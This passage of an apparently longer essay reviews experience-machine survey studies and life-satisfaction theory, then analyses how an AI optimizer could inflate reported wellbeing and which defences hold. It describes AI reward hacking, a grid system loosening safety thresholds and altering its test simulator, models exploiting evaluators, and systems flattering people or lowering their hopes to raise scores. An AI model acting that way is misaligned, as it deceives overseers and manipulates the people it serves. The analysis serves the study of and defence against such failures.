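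In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Richard Rowland objected that Boris's two options differ in more than whether they are real, since life in the machine is also far more enjoyable. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short description of the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of workshop slides, reports two more online surveys of Americans. Both asked people what would be best for themselves, and one added that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

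Professional philosophers are the largest group to have answered whether they would enter the experience machine, with 1,642 answers in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020. The survey's organisers, Bourget and Chalmers, later wrote in *Editors' thoughts* that perhaps they should have asked whether entering is rational.

| Version | Chose the machine (or pill) |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original, 79 students (Weijers) | 16% |
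| Short description of the machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 29% |
| Pill instead of a machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 53% |
| Already inside, no details of real life, 24 students (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in prison, 24 students (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Already inside, real life as a millionaire, 24 students (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Boris, machine far more enjoyable, 77 students (Weijers) | 55% |
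| Boris, both lives equally happy, 81 people (Rowland) | 10% |
| Best for yourself, 140 people (Weijers) | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines, 101 people (Weijers) | 68% |
| Philosophers, asked whether they would enter (PhilPapers) | 13% |

The shares range from 10% to 87%, so no single figure represents what people think of the machine. Some differences are also too small to interpret. For example, De Brigard's 46% and 50% differ by one student.

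### Why people refuse

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People outside the machine want to stay where they are, as do about half of those who imagine being inside it. On this view, Nozick's readers rejected the machine because they preferred the life they knew, and they would have preferred it just as strongly if it had been virtual.

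This explanation rests on a loose comparison, because De Brigard never gave his own students Nozick's version. Rowland and Weijers both point out that his reversed question also has the same bias in the other direction, since the familiar life is now the one in the machine. The philosopher Basil Smith noticed that leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone the students had ever known. When Smith tested a similar story on a broader sample in two countries, 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students in the version where real life was nothing like their experience.

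Weijers's slides give a rough idea of how much status quo bias matters by dividing the rise in the share of people choosing the machine, from Nozick's version to the Boris version, into three steps. Removing distracting details added about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a life split between the two worlds added another 12. The last two steps should weaken attachment to one's present life, so status quo bias may explain more than half of the rise. But even without that bias, nearly half of the students wanted Boris to give up a much more enjoyable life for a real one.

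Distrust of the machine is another explanation for refusing it. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's original machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as worrying that the machine might fail. Without those students, about 44 refused and 13 accepted, so 77% still refused. If those students had all accepted, 44% would have chosen the machine, close to the 42% in Weijers's later survey. Weijers also counted people who found the machine scary or unnatural as overreacting to the story. That is less fair, because Nozick's third reason for refusing is that the world in the machine is artificial.

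*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) tested whether philosophers follow the rules of such stories better than other people and found little support for the idea. Philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions and were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored the rules or imagined things that were not in the story. Some wrote that they couldn't leave a husband or a son, although Nozick had said that nobody needed them to stay. The 77% of philosophers who said in the PhilPapers survey that they would not enter the machine may therefore include many who were thinking of their families.

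Weijers's later surveys suggest that other people matter a great deal, since the share choosing the machine rose from 42% to 68% once family and friends had gone into machines. He treats this as an alternative to the explanation that people value reality, but it can also support Nozick. Participants in the first of these surveys were already told to ignore how their families would be affected, and were promised enhanced versions of all their favourite people inside. Those who stayed out for their family's sake seem to have wanted the actual people rather than better copies, which is a way of caring about what is real.

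Rowland's survey is the most direct evidence that people care about reality. When both lives were equally happy, 73 of the 81 participants wanted Boris to choose the real one. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not offering the answer that the two lives were equally good. He replies that participants had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, more would probably also have chosen the machine.

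A made-up example shows how these explanations can all be partly right. Suppose people rate an ordinary life at 6 for enjoyment and the machine at 9. They also add 2 points for a life that is real and 2 for the life they are used to. Someone outside the machine compares 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 for ordinary life with 9 for the machine and refuses to enter. Someone already inside compares 9 + 2 = 11 for the machine with 6 + 2 = 8 for ordinary life and stays. Boris is used to both, so the points for familiarity cancel out, and he chooses the machine by 9 to 8. If he rated both lives at 9 for enjoyment, he would choose the real one by 11 to 9.

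In that last comparison, people would choose the real life even if reality were worth only a tenth of a point to them. Critics call this the freebie problem. Even a convinced hedonist should allow some small chance that hedonism is false, and Boris gives up nothing by choosing the real life. Rowland's 90% therefore shows that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but not how much. The original Boris survey is a better guide to how much, because people had to give up enjoyment to choose the real life. About half were willing to, which fits Rowland's own view that many people value reality but value a great deal of pleasure more.

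### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists can accept all of these results and deny that they refute hedonism. People care about more than their own wellbeing, so refusing the machine need not show what would be best for them. A father who sits up all night with a sick child, for example, chooses a worse night for himself. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar point about stories in which two lives feel exactly the same. The real life contributes something to the world and the virtual one doesn't, so we may judge the real life better for moral reasons, even if it is no better for the person living it.

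Matthew Silverstein went further in 2000 and argued that even the preference for reality comes from the pursuit of pleasure, because pleasure shapes all our desires. Someone whose real friendships have always brought her pleasure could come to want real friendships even in an imaginary case where false ones would feel just as good. This reply depends on a strong psychological theory, that people are motivated only by pleasure, and their refusal of the most pleasant life on offer is evidence against it. A milder and more plausible version is that part of the reluctance may be dread of the moment of plugging in, much as some people avoid a dentist who would spare them pain later.

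The reply also limits what hedonists can conclude from the newer surveys. According to *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018), hedonists have used these surveys to argue that there is no widespread intuition against the machine. But if people's choices don't show what is good for them, the 55% who chose the machine for Boris can't show that pleasure is all that matters either. Weijers himself concluded that his version gave no strong evidence for or against theories that make wellbeing a matter of mental states.

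In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick wrote that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. The surveys can't settle whether he was right, but they do show that non-philosophers are also reluctant to use the machine, and that their reluctance depends on how one describes it.

### A satisfied life that rests on deception

Suppose an interviewer could send a message into the tank and ask the woman inside how satisfied she is with her life as a whole these days. She believes she is a celebrated novelist with a loving family, so she answers 10. Her answer would pass every check on the survey because it is honest, she uses the scale normally, and no earlier question has influenced it. In the formula, a, c and d are 0, b is 1 and q is 10.

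The life-satisfaction theory of wellbeing therefore looks as vulnerable to Nozick's argument as hedonism does. Plant classes both as theories on which wellbeing consists in a person's mental states. Hedonism counts pleasant feelings and the life-satisfaction theory counts a favourable judgement, but the machine can supply both.

Nozick's 1989 book includes an example with no tank, in which children grow up to have very satisfying lives that depend on deceptions they never discover. Critics and friends only pretend to admire their art, their partners have hidden affairs, and their children secretly detest them. Few parents would wish such a life for a child. Shelly Kagan later made the same point by comparing a businessman whose family and colleagues deceive him for their own gain with a man who feels the same happiness but isn't deceived. An AI system could create a similar deception with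 existing tools, for instance by sending a novelist nobody reads a stream of admiring letters from invented readers.

One way to defend the theory is to add a condition such as Sumner's, that only an informed judgement counts, which excludes the judgements of both the woman in the tank and the artist. The other is to adopt Plant's suggestion that the life-satisfaction theory is really a kind of desire theory, on which wellbeing consists in getting what one wants for one's life as a whole. Philosophers usually think that desire theories escape Nozick's argument, because most people want a real life and the machine doesn't give them one, however things seem from the inside.

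This second defence works only if the desires have to come true. Daniel Haybron notes that satisfaction is an attitude, while the fulfilment of a preference is a state of the world. The woman in the tank wants to write novels and believes that she does, so she is satisfied although her desire is unfulfilled. The objection therefore still applies to a theory that counts her satisfaction. A theory that counts the fulfilment of her desire avoids it, but a survey of her satisfaction can't measure that fulfilment. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, doubts that even desire theories avoid the objection. One difficulty is that a minority of people would like to plug in. If getting what one wants is all that matters, these people would be better off in the tank, which most people find hard to accept.

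Hedonists can insist that pleasure in a tank is as real as pleasure anywhere else, and that most people are wrong to refuse it. Someone who values life satisfaction because people are the best judges of their own lives can't dismiss the refusal so easily, because it is also a judgement about how to live. The woman didn't want such a life before she entered the machine, but the survey records only her later view, produced by the machine, that her life is perfect.

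Even a hedonist who approved of the machine would have no reason to design it around reported life satisfaction. Plant points out that, for a hedonist, feeling satisfied with one's life is only one pleasant state among many, and he compares counting only that feeling to counting only how happy people are on Tuesdays.

### Agreement before and after

The reasons for doubting Nozick's argument are of little help to a designer who wants people's agreement. Status quo bias may make a person's refusal irrational, and a hedonist may be right that the machine would be good for her, but she has still refused. Most people who considered the machine for themselves, in Nozick's version or Weijers's, refused it. The 68% who accepted it did so in a scenario where they had already lost their families and friends. A survey can't replace asking each person, because even if nine in ten had agreed, one in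 ten would still have refused.

The wording of the questions also makes it look as if more people would enter the machine than actually would. In 2018 Weijers asked people to ignore everyone else and say what would be best for themselves, and many who chose the machine on those terms might still not leave their children for it. The answers were also hypothetical, and Smith argued that such surveys are worthless because nobody who fills one in faces the decision. His critics reply that people think more clearly about what is valuable when they are not frightened. That may be true, but consent to a real machine has to come from someone who knows that the offer is real.

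The timing of the question matters at least as much. In De Brigard's study, 46% wanted to stay in the machine, while 16% accepted Nozick's original offer. If both figures applied to the same population, a designer who asked 1,000 people first would get about 160 to agree, while one who put all 1,000 in the machine without asking could later report that 460 wanted to stay. The two figures come from different students and De Brigard's group was tiny, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But status quo bias predicts a gap in this direction, and such a gap gives a system that needs people's approval a reason to act first and ask afterwards. Nozick's breaks every two years would not fully solve the problem, since by then the life in the machine would be the familiar one.

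None of this means that a designer must refuse everyone who wants such a life. Nozick did not object to using the machine for a while, and he asked readers not to compare it with a life of torture, which many people would understandably leave for the machine. In Weijers's survey, people who had felt depressed for more of the previous week were more likely to choose the machine. He tested many characteristics without correcting for their number, so this result may be due to chance. If it is real, the people most willing to enter permanently include some whose reasons might disappear with treatment, which is an argument for offering them a way out and a clear view of the outside when they use it.

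People also enter artificial worlds knowingly. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) gives the example of Second Life, an online world in which users find meaning and fulfilment. These users know that it is a simulation and can log off, so their satisfaction with it is better evidence than the report of someone in the experience machine's tank. To get the same kind of evidence, a designer would have to tell users which of their friends, readers and successes were artificial, and accept the effect on their satisfaction scores.

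## How the ways of raising the score compare

The experience machine is the extreme case, because it would make every honest answer a 10 and a surveyor would find nothing wrong with them. The other ways of raising the score have narrower effects. The table compares them with a real improvement, an unemployed person's return to work. Effect sizes are in points on the 0 to 10 scale unless otherwise noted. In the formula, a and b stand for scale use, q for the judgement itself, c for context and d for misstatement.

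| Way of raising the score | Term | Size | How long it lasts | What it needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the questionnaire | c, and what q refers to | 0.6 (question order), up to 2 (wording) | While the change stays; works once | Control of the questionnaire | Anyone who compares the two versions |
| Teach people to use numbers differently | a, b | 0.8 for a shift of one standard deviation; untried | Unknown; natural differences partly fade in weeks | Repeated contact | Researchers with secret calibration questions |
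| Lower people's hopes | q | Unmeasured | Possibly years | Influence over what people hear | An auditor who reads the messages |
| Arrange a good last moment | q | About 0.3 | Until memory of it fades | Knowledge of the interview date | Researchers who record feelings as they happen |
| Script the answers | d | 3 (invented example) | While the reward or threat lasts | Power over respondents | Reporters; list experiments, if the lie is large |
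| Make unhappy people unreachable | None | 0.6 (invented example) | The day of the survey | Control of telephones or the sample | Statisticians with census records |
| Stimulate the brain | c, later perhaps q | 7.8 (one man) | Minutes, as far as tested | Surgery | Doctors and family |
| Flatter users | c or q | 0.5 to 0.9 on a 1 to 7 rating of the reply | Unknown | A chatbot people talk to | Friends; sceptical testers |
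| Create a convincing illusion | q | Up to the top of the scale (thought experiment) | As long as the illusion | Control of all experience | Only people outside it |
| Find someone a job | q | 0.46 | As long as the job | Work worth paying for | Anyone |

The evidence for these effect sizes varies widely. The 0.6 for question order comes from a large randomised experiment, the 7.8 comes from one patient in one session, and the figures for scripts and missing households are calculated from what officials in Jiangsu reportedly did. Even so, several cheap methods raise the score at least as much as a job does. If the effects of a better question order, a one-standard-deviation shift in scale use and a good last moment added up, they would raise the average by 1.7 points. At the Treasury's price, that is worth £22,100 per person per year, though nobody's circumstances would have changed beyond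 one pleasant day.

An annual survey also uses one day's answer to represent a whole year, so a trick that raises someone's answer for an afternoon counts as much as an improvement that lasts until the next interview. Statisticians who control the questionnaire, the sample and the dates can stop many of these short-lived tricks. It is harder to detect an AI system that persuades people to hope for less, because the persuasion happens in ordinary conversation months before the interview, and the survey itself can be conducted honestly.

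### A planner with two levers

Suppose a planner has a budget B to spend on a town of 100,000 people, and gets credit only for the rise in the town's total life-satisfaction score. It spends x on real improvements, such as clinics and better housing, and the rest, y, on raising people's answers in other ways. The score rises by √x + 0.1y, in thousands of points.

The first units spent on improving lives raise the score the most, and each further unit adds less. After x units, one more adds about 1/(2√x), which is 0.25 when x is 4. When x is 25 it is 0.1, the same as a unit spent on answers. Beyond that point a unit spent on lives adds less than one spent on answers, so the planner puts the first 25 units into lives and the rest into answers, however large the budget.

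| Budget | Spent on lives | Rise in score | Real gain | Real gain if each unit of y costs 0.04 of wellbeing | Real gain from spending everything on lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 150 | 25 | 17.5 | 5 | 0 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 102.5 | 5 | −34 | 31.6 |

With a budget of 100, the score rises by 12.5 while lives improve by 5, half the improvement the same money could have bought. With 1,000, lives still improve by only 5, and about 95% of the reported progress is false. Tricks also tend to do some damage, for example when people give up plans or stop trusting officials. If each unit of y lowers wellbeing by 0.04 in ways the survey misses, the planner's real gain falls to zero at a budget of 150, and with any larger budget the town would be better off without a planner.

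The point at which the planner stops spending on lives depends on how much manipulation raises the score. If each unit of y raises the score by m, the planner spends 1/(4m²) on lives. When m is 0.1, it spends 25 and the real gain is 5. Halving m to 0.05 raises the spending to 100 and the gain to 10, while doubling m to 0.2 cuts the spending to 6.25 and the gain to 2.5. So a planner that gets better only at manipulation does less good in absolute terms.

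This result depends on two assumptions, neither of which always holds. The first is that real improvement has diminishing returns. The Swedish lottery study supports this for money in a rich country, where even large prizes raised satisfaction only slightly. It is much less plausible where many people lack clean water or treatment for depression. If every unit spent on improving lives reliably added 0.2 to the score, the planner would never use the second lever, and maximising the score would do no harm.

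The other assumption is that manipulation has constant returns. Returns could diminish, since removing a bad preamble from a questionnaire works only once, and people who hear the same cheerful message every day may stop listening. If manipulation raised the score by √y instead of 0.1y, the planner would split its budget evenly. Real gains would then keep growing with the budget, to about 22 at 1,000, and the damage would not cancel them until the budget reached 1,250. But the planner would also manipulate from the first pound. Constant returns are most plausible for software, since a persuasive conversation that works on one person costs little to repeat with thousands, and a system can adapt the conversation when it stops working.

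The scale stops at 10, which limits the damage. If the town's average starts at 7, its total can rise by at most 300 thousand points. The cheapest way to reach that maximum costs 2,975, of which 2,950 is spent on changing how people answer, and it leaves the average resident 1.13 points worse off than at the start. In practice the limit would start to matter sooner, because people who already answer 9 or 10 have little room to rise. Once everyone answers 10, the planner has no further reason to manipulate anyone or to improve lives.

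### Objectives that leave something out

The model assumes a particular trick that takes a particular amount of resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about objectives that omit part of what people want. In the paper's setup, a person values several attributes of the world, and the resources for producing them are limited. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world to do better on those.

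One of their examples is a website that ranks content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but the ranking system optimizes only revenue and engagement. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. Moving attention towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four values are 5. But the system keeps shifting attention until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

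Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They also gave conditions under which *any* incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns to each attribute are enough for the second condition, so they are the main cause of the decline here, as in the two-lever model. The result doesn't establish how soon the decline begins.

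A defender of life satisfaction can object that the theorem is about objectives like clicks, which ignore community wellbeing, whereas people rating their lives can take into account anything they care about. This is a good reply as long as respondents know what is happening to them and judge it by their own standards. But their answers can't reflect what they don't know, as with the artist whose admirers are pretending, and the score leaves out everyone who can't answer, such as babies. The objective also ignores how people came by their standards, so an AI system could change those standards in whatever direction raises the score most easily.

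In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic about objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the means, as reported life satisfaction does. They imagine an AI system that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the system loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both changes, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

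Their theorem turns this into a lower limit on how much information a designer must communicate. The limit is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes the system needs because most will turn out to be unattainable. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding system might take terabytes, and that the fallbacks might number millions or billions. These figures are illustrative. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences are more regular than that, since someone who dislikes one kind of pain will probably dislike most others. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the danger is possible than of how much information a designer would need to communicate to avoid it.

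Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a crude objective can make a system useful if something keeps it from optimizing too hard, for instance by holding its behaviour close to a harmless starting point. In the two-lever model, a planner with a budget of 25 spends all of it on lives.

### Pushing a learned score too far

Experiments can show how much optimization is too much, at least for the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because the huge number of judgements they needed would have been expensive to collect from people. They trained smaller models to predict which answers the large model would score higher. Then they optimized a chatbot's answers against the smaller models and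 used the large one to score the results.

The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one the smaller model scored highest, the large model's score followed the curve d × (α − β × d), where α and β depend on the smaller model. Here d is the square root of the distance between the selected answers and the chatbot's ordinary ones, and that distance grows roughly with the logarithm of n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the large model's score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and fall to about 1.16 at 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues guessed the shape of the curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000, so they probably hadn't just fitted noise.

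Random error alone can't explain the fall. If a score is the truth plus independent, well-behaved noise, the real gain is smaller than the score suggests but still grows as the score rises. If all the variance that Benjamin and colleagues' correction removed from life-satisfaction answers behaved like such noise, someone who answered a point above the average would on average be less than half a point more satisfied. A decline requires a worse kind of error, such as answers that score higher because they are bad.

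*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) reported that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to learn the score. The study used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained much smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its verdicts. The predicted curve explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gains. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would increase the gain by only about 40%.

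Aouad and colleagues also derived a rule for how hard to optimize. The permitted distance from ordinary answers should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller distance leaves some of the data unused, and a larger one risks making the answers worse. For their smallest models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They did not test the rule with human judges or full training runs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the same pattern of decline also occurs with a method neither study used, in which developers train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

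These experiments understate the problem for life satisfaction in one respect. The large model that stood in for human judgement stayed the same throughout, so the decline came entirely from the smaller model's errors in imitating it. A system that optimizes people's reported satisfaction can also change the people themselves, for example by frightening them, flattering them or lowering their hopes, and more data about their answers would help it do so.

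### Which defences hold

A defence can help by making manipulation less effective, even if it remains possible. In the two-lever model, halving the return on manipulation doubles the real gain once the budget is large. But a planner usually has several ways to manipulate the score. If the best adds 0.1 per unit spent and the next best adds 0.08, banning the best raises spending on improving lives only from 25 to 39, and the real gain only from 5 to 6.25, because the planner switches to the next best.

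**Independent surveyors.** If an outside body runs the whole survey, the optimizer can't control the questionnaire or the sample. This protects less well against pressure on respondents, as the scripts in Jiangsu showed. It doesn't stop a system from lowering people's hopes or flattering them, because the surveyors would accurately record the resulting answers.

**Hidden measures.** Hiding the measure would have made the Jiangsu scripts harder to write. But the standard life-satisfaction question is public, so a statistics office can hide and rotate only the interview dates, the sample and the supplementary questions.

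Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that language models trained on a flawed score learn to recognise correct answers, predict which answers the score will accept, and reason about the gap. When the researchers changed the evaluator, the models exploited whichever gap still earned a reward. Rotating the survey questions may therefore teach a system to look for weaknesses in each new set. It is safer to keep some questions whose answers never influence the system's reward. Beigi and colleagues also found that these abilities appear before cheating becomes common and that tests for them predict later cheating, which would give auditors some warning.

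**Several measures at once.** If different measures make different mistakes, a trick that exploits one should fail on the others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging several reward models reduces this kind of exploitation. The benefit is smaller when the measures make the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that averaging J measures whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to averaging J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, five measures are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two.

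In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 policies, a true gain of 0.2 points looked like 0.52. Averaging five measures with independent errors would lower the apparent gain to about 0.34. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging five measures would lower it only to 0.45, and averaging a hundred to 0.43.

Life satisfaction, happiness yesterday and a sense that life is worthwhile are likely to share many errors, because the same person reports all three. An electrode at 4 volts could raise them together. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error by comparing the measures with each other, and the measures' agreement may even make the error look like strong evidence. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as how many residents move away or what a person's friends have noticed. One outside check isn't enough, because its own random errors look exactly like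 an error that all the other measures share. Two checks that work in different ways can distinguish these kinds of error.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that shows the same weakness. A small language model was trained on the average verdict of four models, including itself, and its performance still collapsed late in training, as it had with a single evaluator. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a stricter method, which trains a system against a set of plausible scores that all correlate reasonably well with the true goal. The system then has less to gain from exploiting one flaw. But the method requires knowing how closely the scores follow the true goal, and for wellbeing the evidence comes from populations that nobody was trying to manipulate.

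**Calibration questions** can reveal changes in a and b, which the other defences would mostly miss. They can't reveal a change in q or a scripted answer.

**Limits on permitted means.** A rule could forbid a planner to pay for answers, change the questionnaire or operate on people's brains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the theoretical case for such rules. If a robot leaves every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, any gain on the objective is a real gain. With perfect rules of this kind, a planner with a budget of 1,000 would improve lives by 31.6 instead of 5. But the designer has to protect a large and partly unknown set of things, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. Forbidding electrodes is easy, but it is much harder to write a rule that lets a chatbot advise a footballer to take up coaching but forbids it to talk an able student out of university.

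Their other remedy is to let people revise the objective regularly. In the worst case this guarantees nothing, because a robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. If the robot doesn't waste resources, though, people can keep naming the attributes they currently care about most and be sure of some improvement. This also requires that the robot not change the world faster than they can respond, or hinder them from changing its instructions. A system that shapes people's hopes could break that second condition without touching the controls, because it would have influenced the people revising the objective. *What failure looks like* similarly argues that attempts to suppress AI systems that seek influence work only while the defenders understand more than those systems do.

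**Evaluating but never training.** The last defence is to use the score only to check finished versions. Choosing between them still optimizes for the score somewhat. On Gao and colleagues' distance measure, choosing the best of five adds a distance of about 0.8, compared with 10 for the best of 60,000. The rule from Aouad and colleagues would allow roughly 6 with only 600 comparisons, or less if few of them are relevant to the case. The analogy is loose, because new versions of a chatbot differ in more ways than new answers from the same chatbot, and the rule assumes judges who can't be influenced.

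The protection also wears off. If each year's versions start from last year's winner, ten annual choices among five could add up to about 8, which exceeds the rule's limit for 600 comparisons. Developers who see detailed results will also build the next version to do better on them, which makes the score an indirect training signal. An outside evaluator could slow this down by telling the company only whether a version passed and drawing new respondents each time.
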